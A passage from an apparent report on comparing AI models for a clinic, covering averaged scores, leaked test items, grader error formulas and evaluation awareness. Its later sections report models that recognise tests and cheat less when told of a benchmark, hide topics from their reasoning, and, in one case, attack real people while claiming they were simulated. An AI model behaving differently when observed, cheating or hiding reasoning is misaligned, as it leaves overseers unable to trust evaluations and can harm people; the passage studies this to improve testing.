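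Ranks exaggerate the instability somewhat, because the 15 models' overall scores span only seven points and a small change can move a model several places. The researchers also tried 10,000 random sets of weights to check that their original six were not unusual. In 82% of the random sets, the top model was one of the same four. An overall score can therefore help a buyer shortlist models, but it is a poor way to choose among those on the shortlist.

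An average also lets a model offset a loss on one measure with gains on others, and better weights can't prevent this. With nine equal weights, a model could lose 27 points on privacy and offset that by gaining 3.4 points on each of the other eight measures. The clinic should therefore reject any model that exceeds one of its limits, and compare only the remaining models on overall quality or cost.

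Supporters of a single score can argue that a buyer has to pick one model, and so has to weigh the harms somehow. Publishing the weight given to each harm at least lets others see and dispute the judgment. This is a good argument for harms that share a natural unit, such as the staff time needed to correct them, but it doesn't justify letting better results elsewhere offset a harm that the clinic would never accept.

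### Leaked items and unreliable graders

If test questions appear in a model's training data, its score may reflect memorized answers. Leaked accuracy questions can make a weaker model appear to match a stronger one, and a leaked safety test can make a model look cautious when it has only learned which prompts to refuse. Deniz and colleagues used public datasets, so this problem could affect their results. The clinic can write new items and keep them private, or compare each model's results on old items with its results on new ones of the same difficulty.

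Automated graders cause errors of their own. If a grader catches a share *s* of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones, a true harm rate of *p* appears as

*q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

Suppose a grader flags 90% of harmful outputs (*s*) and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones (*f*). Two models with true harm rates of 1% and 2% would then have measured rates of 2.9% and 3.8%, so the second would appear only about 30% more harmful than the first, although its true rate is twice as high. If people check enough of the grader's decisions to estimate *s* and *f*, the researcher can estimate the true rate from the measured rate *q* as (*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

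A grader whose error rates differ between the models is worse, because it can produce a gap where none exists. Suppose both models have a true harm rate of 1%, but the grader wrongly flags 1% of A's harmless answers and 3% of B's, perhaps because B has an unfamiliar style. The measured harm rates are then 1.9% and 3.9%.

In *aiXamine*, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120B graded many of the answers and was also one of the models ranked. The researchers repeated the grading with a Google model and found a correlation of 0.985 between the two sets of scores. The original grader is therefore unlikely to be strongly biased toward OpenAI's models, but both graders could still share errors. To check for these, people should regrade a random sample of each model's answers, including ones the grader passed, without knowing which model wrote them.

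### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested, according to 凤凰网科技's account of AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports similar findings for several Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6.

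A model can recognize a test without changing its behavior. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, distinguishes awareness from invariance, which means behaving the same way whether or not the model believes it is being tested. The 96% figure measures only awareness. Anthropic's own audit linked awareness to some choice the model made in 43% of transcripts, but cheema complains that the audit gave little indication of whether those choices made Mythos 5.2 look safer or less safe.

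Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but describing what the test measured did. Correct and false descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. A model that misunderstands a test's purpose may therefore look less safe than it is.

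The main danger in comparing two models is that the test affects one more than the other. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment in which two Claude models worked on a task that tempted them to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs and the older Fable 5.1 in 57%. When a sentence was added to the start of the prompt saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rates were 7% and 53%, so the gap doubled from 23 percentage points to 46. The experiment was quick and used a single task, and peralice calls the results tentative.

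A researcher can look for this effect by running each prompt with and without such a sentence, or by comparing both models' test results with records of real use. Reading the models' written reasoning is a weaker check. 凤凰网科技 notes that recent models are better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, so a model that never mentions a test may still have recognized it. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

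Good behavior in an obvious test is therefore weak evidence of safety. Bad behavior still counts, even if the model reasoned that nothing was real, because a model that is wrong about this can do real damage. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied a test in which Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people outside the test. In replays, it often attacked and justified this by claiming, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated.

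### What would count against a gap

Finding no significant difference in harm does not show that the models are equally safe, for the same reason that it would not show equal accuracy. The clinic needs an equivalence test for each harm. If both models omit an urgent warning in 1% of replies, the test needs about 6,800 trials per model to have an 80% chance of ruling out a difference of 0.5 percentage points or more. For very rare harms, observing no cases from either model can be enough. If neither model reveals another patient's details in 3,000 independent replies each, their rates probably differ by less than about 0.1 percentage points.

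If a difference in use disappears when both models run behind the same filter, the products still differ, but the models may not. If it disappears when human graders replace the automated one, it was probably a grading error.

A researcher who searches many models for a pair that differs greatly in harm will find one by chance. Twenty models form 190 pairs, and the pair with the largest gap will tend to show a smaller gap on new prompts. The researcher should choose pairs by accuracy before looking at harm scores, publish the results for all of them, and retest those with the largest gaps on new prompts.

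The same procedure could test the general claim that equally accurate models often differ in use. A researcher would measure the differences in harm between many pairs of models matched on accuracy, then compare them with the differences between repeated runs of a single model. If the differences between models were no larger, and the study had enough trials to detect larger ones, accuracy would be a much better guide to acceptability than the evidence so far suggests.
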